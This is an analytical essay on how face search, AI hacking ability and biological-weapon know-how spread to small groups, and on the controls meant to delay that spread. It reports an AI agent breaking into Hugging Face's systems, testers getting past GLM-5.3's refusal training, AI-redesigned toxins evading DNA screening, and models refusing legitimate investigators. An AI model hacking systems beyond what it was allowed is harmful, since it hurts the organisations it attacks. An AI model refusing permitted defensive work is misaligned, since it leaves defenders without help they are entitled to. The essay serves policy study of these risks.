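The numbers are too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The more detailed results suggest some benefit. The group with models did better on 16 of 17 measures, and a further analysis gave a probability of 81% to 96% that models helped people get further through the tasks.

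Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. One reason for reassurance is that models that beat virologists on a written test did not enable many beginners to do the work, even with eight weeks and a laboratory. A group working in secret would also have to find materials, equipment and a place to use them, and would risk attracting attention at each step. For example, sellers of synthetic DNA who screen their orders can end the attempt by refusing a suspicious one.

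One reason for concern is that Active Site tested models from mid-2025, which the laboratories have since replaced several times. Slow evidence is a lasting problem in this field. The trial took a summer, and METR's article about its lessons appeared the following February, whereas Ament and colleagues could test a hacking model in two days once their set-up was ready. A determined group could also spend much longer than the trial's eight weeks. And five people completed the core tasks using only the internet, so some people could get past the barrier even without AI.

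Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree already has some of the practical skill and may lack only knowledge of a particular specialty, which models are good at supplying. A model that is useless to most beginners could therefore still help a few trained people. But trained people also need less help, so a model may add little to what they could do alone. Because its 153 participants were novices, the trial didn't measure how much a model helps trained people.

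The trial supports the limited conclusion that models from mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. It gives no reason to think that better advice can replace materials and equipment, but it is weak evidence about how much late-2026 models could help someone with training. For now, practical skill and physical materials are probably what a small group would lack longest.

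### The three capabilities compared

| | Face identification | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input a small group lacks longest | A gallery, and a firm willing to offer the search | A model that can build exploits; for defended targets, also a way past the defenders | Practical skill and materials |
| Cost to the user | $30 a month | About $50 per breached site in one campaign; $1,000 per Firefox version, after preparation | Unknown, but it includes a laboratory and months of work |
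| Visibility of misuse | The victim rarely finds out | Victims often find out eventually, but a quiet theft can go unnoticed | Preparations are easy to hide; an outbreak is obvious, but its cause may not be |
| Scale of harm | Usually one person at a time | From one website to thousands of companies or millions of users | Possibly very large numbers of deaths |
| Speed of defence | Very slow, since people cannot change their faces | Days for browsers, weeks or months for routers and phones | Months or longer to develop and distribute a new vaccine |

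The face identification case is a good guide to what happens when one developer holds back and another does not. NTechLab released face search after Google had withheld it, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 after Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview. In both cases the first company's caution delayed the spread of the capability but did not prevent it.

It also shows that a user needs little skill once somebody else has assembled the parts. FindFace's users did not have to understand embeddings, and the hacker with 100 characters of instructions did not have to build Cairn. Cairn's author, like the owner of PimEyes, says the tool was not meant for harmful use.

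The comparison with face identification is weakest on cost. Face identification uses a narrow model that was always cheap to run, whereas GLM-5.3 worked for 12 to 48 hours on each Firefox exploit. A group's budget therefore limits how many attacks it can make much more than how many faces it can search. A small group also has to wait for a rich developer to release a model like GLM-5.3, while NTechLab could train its own face identification model.

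Hacking is also easier to defend against than face search. A model that can find a flaw in Firefox for an attacker can find it for Mozilla first, and one update then protects everyone who installs it. No such update exists for the people in PimEyes's gallery. Face search spread for years with almost no effective resistance, but hacking may not follow the same course, because the outcome depends on whether defenders use their head start.

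Face identification is a poor guide even to when small groups could make biological weapons. Face search relied on photographs that a program could copy by the billion, but the materials and practical skill needed for a biological weapon can't be copied that way. Police forces and paying subscribers also supported the firms that built face search, while no company could openly sell a biological weapon to the public. A small group would have to do most of the work itself, which should make the lag behind frontier actors longer than it was for face identification.

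Society can also tolerate far fewer successful attacks than misuses of face identification. After people misused FindFace in 2016, legislators still had time to restrict later products, though few did. The first proof that a small group can make a contagious biological weapon could be an outbreak.

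## Controls on other dangerous capabilities

Governments and developers have to choose controls on dangerous models before they know how much harm the models will do. They disagree about whether to slow the models' spread, prepare for it, or encourage it so that defenders benefit too.

### Slowing the spread

In 2025 Eric Schmidt, who had earlier withheld Google's face search, joined Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of Scale AI, in proposing to keep models that could cause mass harm away from terrorists and criminals. Under their plan, as Helen Toner describes it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help an attacker.

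Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, opposes the plan but accepts most of the reasoning behind it. Better models could make mass attacks much easier, there are enough terrorists that some will try, and existing defences cannot reliably stop the attacks. A single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. Delaying a model's publication is also reversible, whereas a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it.

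She objects that any given ability keeps getting cheaper. A government can monitor the most advanced models by watching the few developers with enormous computing clusters. But to keep a particular ability, such as hacking a power grid, from everyone, it has to watch more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they worked as well as they did because bombs need enriched uranium.

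This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against delay. Small groups cannot yet afford to train a model like GLM-5.3, so they depend on a few rich developers, and a government can restrict those developers without searching private homes. That will get harder as training costs fall and many more companies can train such a model. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, only want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view.

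### Preparing during the lag

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. She wants governments to use this time to make society harder to hurt. Against hacking, they could help power and water companies rework their security, encourage firms to build new models into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. Against disease, they could stockpile protective equipment, improve monitoring, and pay for vaccines that work against many germs. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field.

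Pilz and colleagues also treat this period as critical. They suggest that governments should require leading developers to test for dangerous abilities and report the results, and should then pay for defences that the market does not supply. Leading developers can run far more copies of a model than most attackers can, which helps defenders even when the models on both sides are about equally good. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more fully for such preparation alongside controls on the models themselves.

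The main weakness of this approach is that some attacks have no good defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with one protein model, for which a slightly stronger model cannot find a cure. They want governments to watch for abilities that strongly favour attackers and to prepare ways to restrict those abilities.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly improves models that people have already downloaded. It may already be shorter than she assumed. She wrote that an ability that needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that this took a year or less, and AISI puts the current lag in hacking at four to seven months for models that run in a data centre.

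### Giving every defender a strong model

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open-weight models. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony a Chinese open source GLM-5.2 AI model*. To investigate, Hugging Face's staff first tried using closed models to analyse large numbers of real attack commands and malicious programs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) criticises such filters for failing to distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, which also kept the attacker's data, and any passwords in it, inside the company.

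Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". Filters can hinder people who follow usage policies more than criminals, who ignore them. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that only one organisation can fix the flaws in a closed program, while attackers with AI can increasingly find them from outside. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because its business depends on open models, as Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) points out.

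Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, so giving both the same model helps the gang more. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or dangerous biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. These results support Papadatos on safeguards, but refusals like Claude's also show why Hugging Face's investigators got stuck.

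A developer can give defenders a strong model without releasing it to everyone. TechRadar reports that Hugging Face received restricted access to a model with fewer limits after the break-in. But Hugging Face needed that access during the attack, and a small hospital in a poor country may never get it. The incident also gives less support for releasing the most dangerous models than Delangue suggests. GLM-5.2 could analyse an attack even though it was poor at building exploits, so a model can be useful to investigators without being among the best at breaking in.

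### Early access and delayed release

Developers can slow the spread of a trained model by choosing who gets it first. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a head start of four to five months before Z.ai published the weights of the roughly comparable GLM-5.3. The defenders found thousands of vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that early access helps people find flaws, but a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix.

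When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for a much shorter period, two weeks. In the meantime it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios. The company also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

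Z.ai said the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected, especially at the later stages of building an attack. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The improvement was partly intended, because Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.3 online on 28 August. The delay had lengthened the lag behind Mythos Preview by about a tenth, enough time for two weekly Firefox updates. Screening and monitoring ran only on Z.ai's own servers, so refusal training was the only safeguard released with the weights, and Anthropic's testers got past it easily. The security company Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese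 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

GLM-5.3's licence does little to stop misuse. It allows people to run the model locally, retrain it and use it commercially. It requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to sell access to the model, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. No small group has that much revenue, and a criminal would ignore the licence anyway.

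Two weeks is therefore too short to protect much software, but the practice could still help. A developer that has delayed one release for safety can delay another for longer, and its partners' tests give other defenders a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI go further by requiring organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The companies can keep this limit for as long as they want, but it stops protecting the public once someone else releases a similar model.

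Governments can influence releases without passing a law. The US administration at first asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards, Fortune reports. But the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk reportedly covered only certain closed models, according to The Next Web, and left out open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. In July the administration was weighing a ban on open models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but an American ban would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot.

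### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous capability, so that it doesn't have to rely on refusals that users can remove. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, after noticing that the model got better at exploiting security flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both from the version it planned to publish.

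*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect of the removal. Each task used a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the removal succeeded in 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the published version. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

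Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal took back 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. An attacker might cancel even that by trying more often. If every task is equally hard and each attempt is independent, the chance *p* of success in one attempt follows from

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.81

which gives a *p* of about 42%. Four attempts would then succeed 89% of the time and five 94%, so one or two extra attempts would make up for the missing data. In reality some tasks are harder than others, and the published model may never solve the hardest ones however often it tries.

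Moonshot argues that its open models should not advance the frontier of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an outside test, supports this. It reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. K3.1 Pro was therefore behind the frontier, but no further behind than earlier open-weight models had been.

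Filtering has worked better for biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about dangerous biology. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after training.

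Retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens would cost a few hundred dollars at most, so computing costs would not hold an attacker back for long, though the need to collect enough suitable text and know how to use it might. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering training data therefore works best when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find elsewhere.

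Moonshot's removal may have achieved so little because much of hacking is programming, and a developer can't remove programming from a model that it sells to programmers. Specialised virology is easier to separate from what most customers want. The two experiments differ in too many other ways, including model size, to prove this explanation, but they suggest that filtering works better for biology than for hacking.

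### Chips and distillation

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. The controls aim to limit how many developers can build huge training clusters. They can affect small groups only indirectly, by delaying the companies that publish model weights.

Toner thinks export controls are realistic for that purpose but useless against someone who stacks eight graphics processors in a basement. GLM-5.3 needs about that much hardware. KIberblick gives its minimum as 217 gigabytes of memory, which seven 32-gigabyte gaming cards would supply.

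The evidence on whether chip controls have delayed Chinese developers is poor. The lag in hacking shrank while the controls were in force, but it might have shrunk further without them. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weak evidence of what a developer can do without restricted chips.

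Cloud companies could do more to stop misuse by small groups, since many of these groups would have to rent computers to run a large model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are, look for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. These measures would not catch anyone using their own hardware, and a customer could rent from a company that does not check.

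Limits on distillation make a trained model harder to copy. A developer can ban accounts that send suspiciously many questions, or hide the model's reasoning and show only its answers. Hiding the reasoning looks promising, since the small model in the school maths experiment learned very little from final answers alone. But customers like to see the reasoning, and a rival can ask the model to explain its answers.

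Banning accounts to prevent distillation has a worse record. Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models, and later accused Alibaba of collecting far more exchanges. Even stopping distillation completely would probably only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a rich follower could still train a strong model independently and publish it.

### China's draft export rules

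The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's rules could do more than US rules to slow their spread. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases.

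The exemption is sensible, since a government cannot recall a file that people all over the world have copied. It also means the rules would not affect GLM-5.3. Developers of future models would face a simplified licensing process, which would still give officials a chance to ask for a delay. Refusing all releases would leave small groups with weaker American models such as Amazon's Ergo.

China may not use the rules this way. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, although it named preventing misuse as one of its aims. President Xi Jinping has backed open weights. Graham Webster of Stanford notes in The Next Web that China's existing AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's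 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

### Screening DNA orders

Controls on materials can work even if everybody has a model that can give instructions for making a virus. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, checks who the customer is, and asks questions or refuses if something looks wrong. Pilz and colleagues recommend such screening, along with controls on laboratory equipment, because it does not depend on keeping knowledge secret.

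Tests have found large gaps in the screening of DNA orders. In an experiment made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The orders came from genuine researchers, so a stranger might have faced more questions. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

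Better software can close much of that gap. The harder problem is that a buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. The screening rules that followed President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied to buyers with federal research money, so someone with private funds could still look for a supplier that didn't screen. A law could require every supplier in a country to screen, but buyers could still look abroad.

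Screening is still one of the most promising controls, because it acts on something that small groups can't download. It also places little burden on most legitimate customers. Nobody knows how many attackers it has stopped, since someone who expects a refusal may never place an order.

### What four to seven months allows

A lag of four to seven months helps defenders only if they finish their work before the lag ends. They need time *a* to find the flaws with the new model, time *b* for the vendor to write fixes and time *c* for users to install them. They are protected against those flaws in time if

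a + b + c ≤ L

where L is the lag. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, usually gives the vendor 90 days to fix a problem and users another 30 to install the fix before it publishes the details. If finding the flaws takes a month, the total is about five months. That is a month too long if the lag is four months, and leaves two months to spare if it is seven.

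| Task | Time needed | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping a finished Firefox fix | About a week | Yes |
| Finding, fixing and installing on Project Zero's timetable | About 5 months | Only if the lag is at the longer end |
| Updating routers and phones | Weeks to months after the fix is ready | Sometimes |
| Passing a state law, such as Illinois's 2008 face scan law | About 8 months from introduction to signature | No |
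| Developing a new vaccine, as for Covid-19 | Almost 11 months from genetic sequence to first approval after large trials | No |
| Passing and applying an EU ban, as on face scraping | 46 months from proposal to application | No |

The table overstates how long some defenders have, because it assumes they can all use the new model from the start. An organisation without early access has to wait until the developer releases the model, when less of the lag remains. Some defences also need legal permission. Pilz and colleagues point out that a defensive model may need access to sensitive networks and authority to act without waiting for a person, which creates risks of its own.

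Legislators can't expect to notice a new hacking ability and pass a law before open-weight models catch up. They can pass a general law in advance, as Illinois did with face scans, or give an agency standing powers that apply when a model reaches a stated score on a test. The alternative is better forecasting. Toner gives this as one of two ways to lengthen the buffer, along with limited delays in release. If testers could predict an ability six months before a frontier model had it, legislators would have 10 to 13 months to prepare, which would be enough for a fairly quick state law but far too little for a European one.

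These sums apply only to hacking. In biology the time to prepare is probably longer, but the defences take longer as well.

### Similar controls in face search

Most of these controls have a fairly close counterpart in face search.

| Control | Input it acts on | Counterpart in face search | What the counterpart did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting a closed model to registered users | Trained model, willingness | Clearview's settlement with the ACLU | Stopped most private sales by Clearview |
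| Withholding a model | Willingness | Google's decision not to release face search | Kept Google out; small firms went ahead |
| Licence terms on published weights | Trained model | Non-commercial licences on face datasets | Very little |
| Removing data before training | Training data | None; Microsoft withdrew its photographs after release | Withdrawal left copies and trained models in use |
| Chip export controls | Computing power | US trade restrictions on Chinese face recognition firms | No visible effect on small firms |
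| Screening DNA orders | Materials | None | Not applicable |

Among controls on other dangerous capabilities, registration most resembles one that changed behaviour. Clearview could cut off private customers because it ran every search on its own computers, and Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse users of their closed models for the same reason. Z.ai gave up that power when it published GLM-5.3 for others to run on their own computers. The model's licence now resembles the dataset terms that programmers ignored.

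Chip controls could delay the developers that small groups depend on, even though similar restrictions had no visible effect on PimEyes. NTechLab needed four servers to compete with Google, whereas a frontier language model may need hundreds of thousands of chips, which are much harder to obtain unnoticed.

The law that had the most effect on face search let ordinary people sue for fixed sums, and none of the controls above does that. A similar law could make an American company such as Amazon more cautious about publishing a model that is good at hacking. It would probably have much less effect on Z.ai or Moonshot, because victims would have trouble collecting money in China, just as European regulators have had trouble collecting it from Clearview in America.
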